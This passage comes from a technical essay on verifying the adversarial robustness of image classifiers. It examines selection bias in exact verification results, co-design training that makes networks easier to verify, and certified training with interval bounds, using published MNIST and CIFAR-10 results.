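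Suppose researchers train each of the 100 network designs in the example with method A and then with method B, and the same 20 designs are verifiable under both. Let D be the gain in robust accuracy from switching to B. The formula for R also applies to D, so the bias in the measured gain is Cov(D,V)/P(V=1). *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2019) uses a general version of this relation for randomised trials. The bias is zero if the gain is uncorrelated with verifiability, even if robustness itself is strongly correlated with it.

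| Hypothetical case | Gain in the 20 verifiable designs | Gain in the 80 others | Average gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gain everywhere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Smaller gain in the others | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.036 | 0.064 |

In the second row, the exact results would overstate method B's average benefit almost threefold. A finding that B beats A on small networks is therefore safer than a finding about how robust those networks are, but only if there is reason to think B helps other networks about as much.

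Training can also change which networks are verifiable. Suppose each design is equally robust whether it is trained with method A or B, but B makes 40 more designs verifiable, all with a robust accuracy of 0.40. The 20 verifiable networks trained with A still average 0.60, while the 60 verifiable networks trained with B average (20 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.40)/60, or about 0.47. Method B therefore appears to lower robust accuracy by about 0.13.

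*Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* (Mathur and Shpitser, 2024) describes the same problem in a company that introduces flexible hours to reduce sick leave. If flexible hours also persuade employees with chronic illnesses to stay, current staff with the programme and current staff without it are different groups of people. The difference in their sick leave is therefore not the effect of the programme on any fixed group.

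Unlike medical researchers, who usually can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, verification researchers can test both networks on the same image. They can then compare the networks using only the images for which the verifier finishes on both. The result is exact for those images, but the others may not show the same gain.

### Can reweighting remove the bias?

If the measured networks differ from the target population in a known way, one remedy is to give more weight to the networks that resemble that population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain when this works. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can average the Los Angeles effects for each age group, weighting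 each by that group's share of New York's population.

The method can fail if the researchers use language skills as a stand-in for age. New Yorkers might acquire the same skills at a younger age. Skill levels would then differ between the cities even if ages did not, and reweighting would introduce an error. Researchers can't tell from the skill data alone whether the cities differ in age or in how early people acquire the skills. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result carries over is a causal question, because it depends on why the populations differ.

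Matching networks by their number of unstable units could mislead researchers in a similar way. A network may have few unstable units because it is small or because certified training made most of its units stable, so the matched networks could have little else in common and need not be equally robust.

Reweighting also requires that every relevant kind of member of the target population have some chance of entering the study, a condition Degtiar and Rose call positivity of selection. Current verifiers can't measure the robust accuracy of a large modern image classifier, so there are no results to weight. In such cases, Degtiar and Rose say researchers can narrow the claim to a population that the study represents, keep the wider claim and state its limits, or run a different study.

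Andrews and Oster propose a way to estimate how much hidden differences between selected cases and the rest would matter. They apply it to a trial of working from home at a Chinese call centre, where about half of the workers had volunteered. Correcting for known differences between volunteers and other workers raised the estimated gain in performance from 0.271 to 0.289. The true average gain would be zero only if hidden differences caused a bias about 16 times as large as the known ones did, in the opposite direction. But the method assumes that selection is mild, which is hard to defend for verifiable networks because they often differ from ordinary ones in size, training and accuracy all at once.

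### Reluplex on 90 cases

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used exact verification to find out whether adversarial training makes a network more robust or merely defeats the attacks known at the time. They trained an MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units, which classified 97% of images correctly, and a second version with adversarial training. They then took 10 test images and looked for the smallest change that would turn each one into each of the nine other digits. This gave 90 cases per network. (The critical ε of an image would be the smallest of its nine distances.)

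In each case, a standard attack produced a first adversarial example, and Reluplex then searched for closer ones, to a precision of 0.001. If Reluplex ran out of time, the researchers recorded the smallest distance found. Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases for the standard network and 81 of the 90 for the adversarially trained one. The table shows average distances, measured as the largest change to any pixel.

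| Cases | Standard, attack | Standard, after Reluplex | Adversarial, attack | Adversarial, after Reluplex | Ratio after Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 finished for both networks | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.180 | 0.165 | 4.2 |
| All finished for each network (38 and 81) | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 5.1 |
| All 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 3.3 |

The paper's main result is the ratio of 4.2. (It calls this a 423% improvement, but a distance 4.23 times as large has increased by 323%.) The researchers were right to use the 35 shared cases. Adversarial training changed which cases Reluplex could finish, so the ratio of 5.1 compares different sets of cases.

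The ratio of 4.2 is exact for the 35 cases, apart from rounding and the search precision, but neither it nor 3.3 is the true ratio for all 90. The 3.3 counts each unfinished case at an upper bound, and a closer adversarial example may exist. The standard network has 52 such cases and the other has nine, so the standard network's average is probably more inflated, which would make 3.3 too low. If each unfinished distance could lie anywhere between zero and its upper bound, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.8 to 12.7. The attack distances give a better guess. In the finished cases, the attack came on average within about 12% of the smallest possible change for both networks. If it did equally well in the unfinished cases, the true ratio is close to 3.5, the ratio of attack distances over all 90 cases.

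The averages also show that the 35 shared cases are not typical. Reluplex finished another 46 cases only for the adversarially trained network. The average exact distance on that network works out at about 0.214 for those 46, compared with 0.165 for the 35. So the adversarially trained network tended to be harder to fool in the cases that Reluplex failed to finish for the standard network.

Using only the 35 shared cases can overstate or understate the benefit of adversarial training, depending on whether the benefit is expressed as a ratio or a difference. The ratio between the two networks' attack distances is 4.3 on the 35 cases and 3.5 on all 90, so the shared cases overstate the gain, but the difference is 0.138 on the 35 cases and 0.156 on all 90, so by that measure they understate it. Adversarial training clearly helped on average by either measure, and even the lowest possible ratio,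 2.8, is a large improvement.

Adversarial training did not help in every case. In 7 of the 35, the smallest successful change was on average 12.8% smaller for the adversarially trained network. The attack's errors also varied. In many cases, the closest adversarial example was 30% or 40% nearer than the one the attack found, because the attack had stopped at the closest example in its neighbourhood and missed a closer one elsewhere.

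Carlini and colleagues state that their results strictly hold only for the networks and inputs they tested, and that it is an open question how to choose representative inputs. Ten images and one network of each kind are a small basis for broader conclusions, though they also argue that a defence that fails on large datasets would probably fail on small ones too.

They also could not explain why the adversarially trained network was easier to verify. They had expected it to be harder, because its adversarial examples were further away and the solver had to search a larger region. One possible explanation was that fewer of its ReLUs switched on or off. To test this, they counted the units that changed state between each original image and its adversarial example, and found no significant difference between the networks. This does not quite rule out the explanation, because a unit can have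 the same state at both points and a different one elsewhere within the radius. The cause matters for predicting which cases will be missing from the results, especially since later studies of other networks found that adversarial training made verification harder.

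## What changes when a network is built for the solver?

Carlini and colleagues could not explain why adversarial training had made their network easier to verify. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) offer a possible reason in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. Consider a network with no hidden units, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixels. An attacker who may change every pixel by ε can change a score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Adversarial training therefore penalizes that sum, and such a penalty is known to drive many weights to zero. They also saw sparse layers, in which most weights are zero or nearly zero, in deeper networks. This sparsity leaves fewer terms to handle for a verifier that uses linear equations.

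In larger networks this effect is too weak to help much. Xiao and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 4,804 hidden units on MNIST, using adversarial training alone, and gave the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues an hour per image. At ε = 0.1 it proved only 19 of the first 100 images robust. They then changed the network to suit the solver, an approach they call co-design.

### Sparsity and stability

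L1 regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Weights that contribute little to accuracy shrink towards zero, and each zero removes a term from the solver's equations. Smaller weights also tend to narrow the range of each unit's sum, so fewer units are unstable, but the network's output can't change as much in response to changes in its input. Small-weight pruning then sets every weight below 0.001 in magnitude to zero, which hardly alters the function.

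ReLU pruning simplifies units that rarely switch. If fewer than 10% of training images turn a unit on, the method replaces its output with zero. If fewer than 10% turn it off, the method removes its ReLU, so the unit passes its sum along unchanged. The solver then never has to split on that unit, but the network loses the unit's original behavior on the minority of images.

The ReLU-stability loss acts during training. For each unit it adds the term

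−tanh(1 + u·l),

where u and l are upper and lower bounds on the unit's sum over all allowed inputs, and tanh is a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1. If both bounds have the same sign, the unit is stable, u·l is positive and the term is close to its minimum of −1. If the signs differ, u·l is negative and the term rises towards 1. Take the toy network with margin 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Around x = 0 with ε = 0.8, each unit has bounds of −0.8 and 0.8, and its term is −tanh(0.36), or about −0.35. Around x = 0.5 with ε = 0.3, both units are stable, u·l is 0.16 and each term is about −0.82.

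Stability restricts the function more than sparsity does. The margin of a ReLU network can bend only where a unit switches, so if every unit is stable over the allowed inputs, the margin is linear there. The toy margin 1 − |x| bends at x = 0, and no network whose units are all stable around 0 can reproduce it. Suppose that training adds 0.8 to each unit's sum and changes the output constant to some number c:

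m(x) = c − ReLU(x + 0.8) − ReLU(0.8 − x).

For x from −0.8 to 0.8, neither sum is negative and the margin is c − 1.6, so the solver needs no split. Beyond that range the margin is c − 0.8 − |x|, so the critical ε is c − 0.8. With c = 2.6 the critical ε rises from 1 to 1.8, and with c = 1.7 it falls to 0.9. A change that makes a network easier to verify can therefore raise or lower its robustness.

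The bounds in the loss come from interval arithmetic, because the solver's bounds would take too long to compute during training. Simple intervals can be too wide. If one unit computes z + 2 and another 2 − z, with z between 0 and 1, their sum is always 4, but simple intervals give a range from 3 to 5. Xiao and colleagues use an improved version that lets such terms cancel when both units are always on. On one of their MNIST networks, it still counted 29% more unstable units in the third layer than the verifier did. The loss also penalises these extra units, although the verifier would never have split on them.

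### From 19% to 94% on MNIST

The table shows the results as Xiao and colleagues added the methods one at a time. The verifier ran on all 10,000 test images. The time limit was 120 seconds per image, except in the first row, where it was an hour.

| Training, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy | Attacked | Proved | Unsettled | Unstable units | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19% (of 100) | 77% (of 100) | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
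| + L1 regularisation | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% | 13.81% | 505 | 22 s |
| + small-weight pruning | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% | 5.80% | 503 | 12 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% | 2.87% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + stability loss | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% | 0.05% | 101 | 0.5 s |

Proved accuracy rose by 75 points while accuracy on unaltered images fell by half a point. Attacked accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the five networks are about equally robust and differ mainly in how often the solver finishes. We can't be sure, because the first network's true robust accuracy on its 100 images could be anywhere from 19% to 96%. But anyone who used proved accuracy to measure robustness would conclude that L1 regularisation had more than quadrupled robustness.

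A heavier weight on the stability loss has a larger effect. One MNIST network trained this way had 16% as many unstable units as the same network trained without the loss, and the verifier ran 65 times faster. Accuracy fell by one point.

### Which CIFAR-10 network is more robust?

CIFAR-10 is harder, and accuracy falls more. At a radius of 8/255, adding the stability loss lowered accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under attack from 31.28% to 26.78%, but raised proved accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this rise mainly to faster verification. The average number of unstable units fell from 666 to 54, and the share of images on which the verifier timed out fell from 26.4% to 2.5%.

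The true robust accuracy of the network trained without the loss lies between 7.09% and 31.28%. For the network trained with the loss, PGD gives a range of 20.27% to 26.78%, but the verifier found adversarial examples that PGD missed, which lowers the upper limit to 22.74%. The second range lies entirely inside the first, so either network could be more robust. The same is true in all five settings tested.

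| Setting | True robust accuracy without stability loss | With stability loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 91.58–94.45% | 94.33–94.38% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 86.45–90.71% | 89.79–89.98% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 77.99–83.83% | 80.68–81.70% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 45.53–50.23% | 45.93–47.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 7.09–31.28% | 20.27–22.74% |

On MNIST, attacked accuracy differs by less than half a point between the two networks in each row, so the stability loss probably changed robustness little. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD overstated the robustness of the network trained with the stability loss by 4 to 6.5 points. If PGD overstated the other network's robustness by as much, that network's true figure is about 25% to 27%, and the stability loss made the classifier less robust while nearly tripling the proved figure. Xiao and colleagues suspect that a good CIFAR-10 classifier may need more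 unstable units than their training left.

Network size can have a similar effect on proved accuracy. The researchers also trained a larger MNIST network with the stability loss at ε = 0.3. It was slightly more accurate under attack than the small one (93.25% against 92.05%), but its proved accuracy was only 59.6% on the first 1,000 images, because the verifier timed out on 24.1% of them. Its true robust accuracy could be as high as 83.7%, slightly above the small network's maximum, but a researcher who picked networks by proved accuracy would choose the small one.

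### Networks of zeros and ones

A more drastic change is to give up real-valued units. In a binarised network, each hidden unit outputs 0 or 1 and each weight is −1, 0 or 1. A unit's output then depends on whether at least (or at most) b of a list of simple statements are true, where b is a whole number fixed by training. Verifying the network becomes a problem in logic, and Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, adapted a solver for logical formulas to handle such counts directly. This avoids the rounding errors that can affect proofs about real-valued networks.

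The researchers made two main changes to suit their networks to the solver. First, they spread the zero weights evenly over the layers. An older method set 81% of the weights in a small MNIST network to zero, but only 16% of those in its first layer, and the solver averaged 756 seconds per image. With a method that set 91% of the first layer's weights to zero, it averaged 0.002 seconds. Accuracy was almost the same (97.59% and 97.35%). Second, they penalized large values of b, because the solver gets an answer sooner for a unit with a small b. On a larger CIFAR-10 network trained for a radius of 8/255, this penalty cut the average solving time from 206 seconds to 0.009, but accuracy fell from 53.91% to 35.17%.

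In that last case, we know that the network with the penalty is more robust. Its exact robust accuracy was 20.08%, while the network without the penalty had an attacked accuracy of 15.32%, so its true robust accuracy can't be higher than that. The penalty made the network both easier for the solver and more robust, but reduced its accuracy on unaltered images by more than a third.

Jia and Rinard's solver finished on every test image in the settings below. It took less than 0.2 seconds per image on average, including setup time, whereas the verifier in Xiao and colleagues' experiments took between 5 and 66 seconds on their small networks.

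| Setting | Binarised, large: accuracy | Robust (exact) | Real-valued, small, with stability loss: accuracy | Robust (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 97.46% | 91.68% | 98.68% | 94.33–94.38% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 96.36% | 77.59% | 97.33% | 80.68–81.70% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 47.35% | 30.49% | 61.12% | 45.93–47.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 35.00% | 22.55% | 40.45% | 20.27–22.74% |

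Jia and Rinard describe the proved accuracy as comparable in most cases. That is fair for three of the four rows, but at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 the binarised network's proved accuracy is at least 15 percentage points lower.

Binarised networks also differ from real-valued ones in how they resist attack and in how accurately attacks measure their robustness. They round each pixel before the first layer, and on MNIST the rounding step is 0.61. A black pixel that an attacker lightens by 0.3 still rounds to 0, so the attacker cannot use the black background that fills most of each image. Gradient attacks are also less reliable, because a unit that jumps between 0 and 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere and the attack has to use a substitute gradient. One small MNIST network, trained at ε = 0.1 and tested at 0.3, had an accuracy of 70.68% under PGD attack and a proved accuracy of 25.45%. The solver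 timed out on only 0.01% of images, so nearly all of the 45-point gap comes from successful attacks that exist but PGD missed. That gap would be a poor estimate of PGD's error on an ordinary ReLU network.

### Newer methods and their costs

*Training for Verification* (Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 ways of making units stable, using three verifiers and three network designs. One new method shifts the constant in a unit's sum just far enough that the sum no longer changes sign. Another removes units that are almost always off within the allowed changes. In a network with six layers of 256 units, the older stability loss raised the share of stable units by 55 percentage points without reducing accuracy. In the best case, a verifier solved 5.92 times as many problems with no drop in accuracy, and giving up about one point of accuracy brought further gains. The convolutional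 CIFAR-10 network gained little because nearly all its units were already stable. The study counts both proofs and counterexamples as solved problems, so its totals do not show whether the networks became more or less robust.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, train networks without using bounds. For each training image, their method searches for a nearby image on which the hidden layers respond as differently as possible, and penalises the difference. They compared the resulting network with one trained using the stability loss and two trained adversarially. On the largest MNIST design at ε = 0.2, all four networks had an attacked accuracy of about 96%, but the verifier proved 46.3% of images robust for the new method and at most 2.3% for the others. Accuracy on unaltered images was 99.0% for the new method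 and 99.1% to 99.3% for the others.

The paper describes the method as preserving accuracy, and its MNIST results support this. The results for its largest CIFAR-10 network, at a radius of 2/255, are less favourable. The verifier had 180 seconds for each of 200 images.

| Training | Accuracy | Attacked | Proved | Stable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 10.0% | 0 | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 77.8% | 60.1% | 1.0% | 17.0% |
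| New method, tuned for accuracy | 83.3% | 61.0% | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| New method, tuned for verification | 77.0% | 66.7% | 25.6% | 80.1% |

Giving up one point of accuracy raised attacked accuracy from 10% to 61%, but the verifier could still prove almost no images robust. Giving up another six points made a quarter of the images provable, while attacked accuracy rose by only six more points. Most of the accuracy lost to co-design on this network seems to have gone toward provability. But on a smaller network, Liu and colleagues increased the penalty in steps and found that proved accuracy stopped improving when accuracy reached 70%. Further increases made more units stable and shortened the verifier's running time, but accuracy fell to 66% and the verifier proved no more images robust.

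A network can also be rebuilt after training. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, go through the layers one by one and look for the smallest weights that keep every image in a validation set in the same class and each unit on or off for the same images. They ran a complete verifier on the original and rebuilt versions of a small MNIST network with two layers of 50 units. For 200 test images, they checked, for each of the nine wrong classes, whether an allowed change to the image could produce it. The table gives the results for these 1,800 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per image.

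| Original network | Rebuilt: robust | Rebuilt: not robust | Rebuilt: timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Not robust | 269 | 275 | 261 |
| Timeout | 927 | 0 | 27 |

The rebuilt network is robust in at least 1,237 cases, compared with at most 995 for the original, even if every timeout is counted as robust. So rebuilding made this network more robust, and an exact result for the new version would overstate the old one's robustness by at least 242 cases, or 13 percentage points. The two networks had agreed on every validation image, so agreement on unaltered images is little evidence that two networks are equally robust.

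Baninajjar and colleagues also rebuilt networks that detect epileptic seizures and irregular heartbeats. Average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5% for seizures and rose from 91.5% to 92.0% for heartbeats. They point out that a missed seizure can be fatal, so a loss of three points matters.

### The case for co-design

Xiao and colleagues argue that researchers miss an opportunity by treating training and verification as separate steps. An engineer who needs a classifier can choose which one to use, so if a modest change in training produces a network that a solver can handle, there is little reason to train an intractable one. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) has a similar aim, using pruning to balance accuracy and robustness against ease of formal analysis. On this view, the verifiable network is the product rather than a biased sample, and if people deploy that network, it is the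 right one to measure.

This reply succeeds for claims about the deployed network, because the only missing evidence is then about inputs that nobody tested or that the verifier didn't finish. The argument is particularly good for binarised networks. They suit small devices because they are fast and use little energy, and the solver analyses the same logic that the device runs. The loss of accuracy is also small on MNIST, where Xiao and colleagues' stability loss reduced accuracy by less than half a point at each of the three radii they tested.

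On CIFAR-10, the better choice of network depends on what the user needs. Someone who requires a guaranteed minimum should prefer the network with a proved accuracy of 20.27% to the one with 7.09%, even if the second is more robust, because nobody can demonstrate that it is. But a user who mostly sees unaltered pictures would lose ten points of accuracy by choosing the first. It would also be hard to require verifiability of image classifiers in general, because in these experiments it reduced accuracy much more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Two small datasets are weak evidence of a trend, but they give no reason to expect the loss to disappear on harder tasks.

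Measuring a network built for the solver does not establish how robust an ordinary network is. Xiao and colleagues call their method universal, meaning that it works with any training procedure and should speed up any exact verifier. This implies that engineers could rebuild many networks in a verifiable form, but not that a measurement of the rebuilt network describes the original. Baninajjar and colleagues compared such a pair directly, and the two networks received opposite verdicts in 269 cases. There is no standard correction, because solver-friendly changes raised robustness in that experiment and in Jia and Rinard's CIFAR-10 network but probably lowered it in Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 8/255.

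Some verification researchers make the same objection. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) notes that methods which add stability by changing the network "do not verify the original neural network". Its verifier does not change the network and instead looks for units that become stable during the search, as both units of the original toy network do after one split. Improvements of this kind let researchers measure more ordinary networks, whereas co-design adds networks that nobody would have trained without a solver in mind. A larger verified network is therefore evidence about ordinary networks of that size only if it was trained in the ordinary way.

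## What changes when a network is trained on provable bounds?

The ReLU-stability loss makes a network easier to verify by discouraging unstable units. Certified training includes a computed bound on the worst case in the loss, so it more directly favors networks whose robustness can be proved. The largest networks with exact results were mostly trained this way, so any other effect of this training is a possible source of bias.

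### Training on intervals

Nearly all current certified training uses the interval bounds introduced earlier, a method known as interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP describes the allowed inputs by a midpoint and a radius for each pixel. A layer with weights W and constants b turns the midpoints c into Wc + b and the radii r into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. IBP applies each ReLU to both ends of its input range. The last layer yields a lower bound on the margin over each rival class. Training then computes the usual classification loss from these lower bounds instead of the actual margins, which takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

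Suppose the toy network has an adjustable slope a:

m(x) = 1 − a·ReLU(x) − a·ReLU(−x).

Around x = 0 with ε = 0.8, the smallest margin is 1 − 0.8a, so the network is robust if a is below 1.25. IBP treats both ReLU terms as able to reach 0.8 at once, so its bound is 1 − 1.6a, which is positive only if a is below 0.625. Between these two values the network is robust but IBP can't prove it, and IBP training keeps pushing a down. With two classes, the usual loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). At a = 1, the true worst-case loss rises by 0.36 per unit of a and the IBP loss by 1.03, so IBP training pushes the function to be flatter almost three times as strongly as training on the true worst-case loss would.

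Flattening can reduce accuracy. Suppose the training data also contain the point x = 1, which belongs to the rival class. The network classifies it correctly only if its slope a is above 1. Any network with a slope between 1 and 1.25 classifies both points correctly and is robust around 0, but IBP cannot prove that any of these networks is robust.

### What can intervals prove?

The conflict in this example comes partly from the way the network computes its margin. Consider a version with five units:

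m(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(0.8 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) − ReLU(x − 0.8) − ReLU(−x − 0.8).

This equals 1 − |x| for every x, like the original toy network with a = 1. But at ε = 0.8 the last two terms are always zero, the large ReLU term lies between 0 and 0.8, and IBP returns the correct minimum of 0.2. IBP proves this version robust at every radius below 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the original. The critical ε is 1, but for any ReLU network that computes this function, IBP fails to prove robustness at some radius below 1.

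The last statement follows from a theorem in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021). The theorem concerns three points at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle point in a different class from the other two. The function 1 − |x| separates them and is robust around each point at every radius below 1, which is half the distance between neighbouring points. No ReLU network of any shape can separate them such that IBP can prove it robust at all of these radii. Networks with one hidden layer face a stricter limit. At a radius of 0.5, IBP cannot prove such a network robust on nine points of alternating class spaced 2 apart, if the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point, even though a network with one hidden layer that is robust on such points always exists.

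Mirman and colleagues argue that these limits explain why proved accuracy lags so far behind ordinary accuracy, but this is doubtful for image classifiers. The three-point theorem concerns radii that reach the midpoint between classes, and the usual radii of 1/255 to 8/255 are much smaller than the differences between most images of different classes. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) also restates a positive theorem from 2020. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that IBP's output ranges are correct to within that error. Accurate networks that IBP can prove robust therefore exist in principle, but the theorem does not show that training will find one.

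Tighter bounds can be exact for more functions. Baader and colleagues show that the linear relaxation a solver uses before it splits can be exact for networks that compute |x| or any other convex piecewise-linear function of one variable. It cannot be exact on every input range for a network that computes max(x, y), even though that function has only two variables.

Training with tighter bounds has usually produced worse networks, apparently because the resulting loss is harder to minimise. Researchers have instead kept IBP and used less of it.

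### Mixing intervals with attacks

SABR attacks the network to find a bad input, then applies IBP only to a small box containing that input. In the toy network, the attack might find x = 0.8. If the box has a tenth of the full radius, it runs from 0.64 to 0.8. Both units are stable there, and IBP gives the exact minimum, 1 − 0.8a, so the training loss penalizes only a lack of robustness.

TAPS applies IBP to the early layers and an attack to the later ones, so that IBP's overestimate of the worst-case loss and the attack's underestimate partly cancel. STAPS does the same within a small box like SABR's. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss under attack and the IBP loss. None of these losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low loss does not prove that the network is robust, and a verifier is still needed after training.

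*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) compares these methods on a single architecture, a seven-layer convolutional network with over ten million parameters. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The lower figure for unstable units comes from sampling 50 points around each image, and the higher one comes from IBP. CROWN-IBP is an older method that uses tighter bounds for the last layer.

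| Training | Unstable units | Proved by IBP alone | Proved by complete verifier | Attacked | Attacked minus proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.0–1.3% | 54.22% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 0.11 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.2–1.7% | 49.92% | 57.11% | 57.28% | 0.17 |
| TAPS | 1.0–1.7% | 28.22% | 61.27% | 62.62% | 1.35 |
| STAPS | 1.3–2.6% | 0.72% | 64.21% | 66.09% | 1.88 |
| SABR | 1.4–2.8% | 12.12% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 1.95 |
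| MTL-IBP | 1.5–3.4% | 0.62% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 3.28 |

For the network trained with plain IBP, intervals alone prove nearly everything that the complete verifier can. The MTL-IBP network was trained with a weight of only 1% on the IBP loss. Intervals prove almost nothing for this network, but the complete verifier proves more than for any other network in the table. A small amount of interval training was enough to make a network of this size tractable for the complete verifier.

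### The cost compared with adversarial training

Mao, Balauca and Vechev also trained the same architecture adversarially, with PGD and with a newer method called EDAC. They ran the verifier on only the first ten test images for these networks, with 1,000 seconds for each image, and it proved none of the images robust.

| Setting | Training | Accuracy | Attacked | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | PGD | 99.47% | 98.97% | None of 10 |
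| | TAPS | 99.16% | 98.58% | 98.52% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | None of 10 |
| | TAPS | 98.56% | 94.66% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | None of 10 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | None of 10 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | PGD | 46.78% | 33.16% | None of 10 |
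| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

On MNIST at 0.1, training for provable bounds lowers accuracy by less than half a point, both on unaltered images and under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it lowers accuracy by about ten points on unaltered images and five points under attack. At 8/255, the MTL-IBP network is almost 25 points less accurate than the EDAC network on unaltered images and more than six points less accurate under attack.

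Ten images are a small sample. If a quarter of all images could be proved robust, all ten attempts would still fail about 6% of the time. Adversarial training also doesn't always prevent proofs of robustness. Ferrari and colleagues proved about half of all images robust at the same radius for the adversarially trained ConvBig network, though that network was much less accurate.

The adversarially trained networks look more robust on CIFAR-10, but their attacked accuracy is only an upper bound. At 2/255, the true robust accuracy of the MTL-IBP network lies between 64.41% and 67.69%. The PGD network is more robust unless attacks overstate its robustness by at least 4.7 points, and at 8/255 the EDAC network is more robust than the MTL-IBP one unless they overstate it by about 6.5 points. MNIST at 0.3 allows a firm conclusion in the other direction. The proved accuracy of the TAPS network is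 higher than the attacked accuracy of the PGD network, so certified training produced the more robust of these two. (EDAC reached 95.02% under attack, so the comparison with that method remains open.)

Certified training can also do well under attack on CIFAR-10. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found that plain IBP had higher accuracy under attack than ten-step PGD training at large radii, when the network was fairly shallow and the training schedule was long.

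Newer methods have reduced the loss of accuracy only slightly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses an adversarially trained "teacher" to train a "student" of the same architecture. The student learns to match, on attacked images, the teacher's predictions for the unaltered ones, and its training loss also includes an IBP term. Its proved accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, both slightly above MTL-IBP. At 2/255, the student is less accurate than its teacher by 9.5 points on unaltered images and 4.0 points under attack. At 8/255, the gaps are 19.9 and 5.3 points.

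A different architecture may help more at large radii. Melis and colleagues list a proved accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255 for SortNet, which replaces ReLUs with a design whose output never changes by more than its input. At 2/255, however, SortNet reaches only 56.94%.

Some of the apparent progress comes from how researchers choose settings. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tried 300 configurations of each method on each benchmark, looking for the best combinations of ordinary and proved accuracy instead of a single winner. Older methods did much better than in previously published results. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, plain IBP and CROWN-IBP were still among the best methods, and proved accuracy had barely improved since IBP training was introduced.

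Another kind of selection comes from tuning settings on the test images, which researchers in this field, including the CTBench team, commonly do. In the same study, Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, and every method did worse on the test set. Published accuracies for certified networks therefore somewhat overestimate accuracy on new images, even though each proof is correct.

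### What the trained networks have in common

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao, Balauca and Vechev found about three times as many unstable units in the EDAC network as in the IBP one. Both had far fewer than a network with ordinary training. These figures come from sampling, which can miss a unit that switches only in a small part of the allowed region. For certified networks, the IBP upper bound is close to the sampled figure, so sampling can have missed only a few unstable units. The other networks have no such check, and the true difference may be larger.

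Certified training also changes how many units are on for an unaltered image. With ordinary training, 43% of units are on for MNIST and 36% for CIFAR-10. IBP training is known to switch units off, because a unit that is always off adds nothing to the width of the intervals. On MNIST at 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off even more units than IBP did, yet their networks were more accurate, contrary to researchers' assumption that switching units off harms accuracy. At 0.3 they kept more units on than IBP and were again more accurate. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, no certified method kept more units on, although adversarial training did.

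How well intervals fit a network is separate from how many of its units are stable. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define tightness as the width of the true output range divided by the width that IBP computes. In the toy network at ε = 0.8, the margin varies by 0.8a and IBP computes a width of 1.6a, so the tightness is 0.5 whatever the slope. The five-unit version has a tightness of 1. A network can therefore become provable by getting flatter, tighter, or both.

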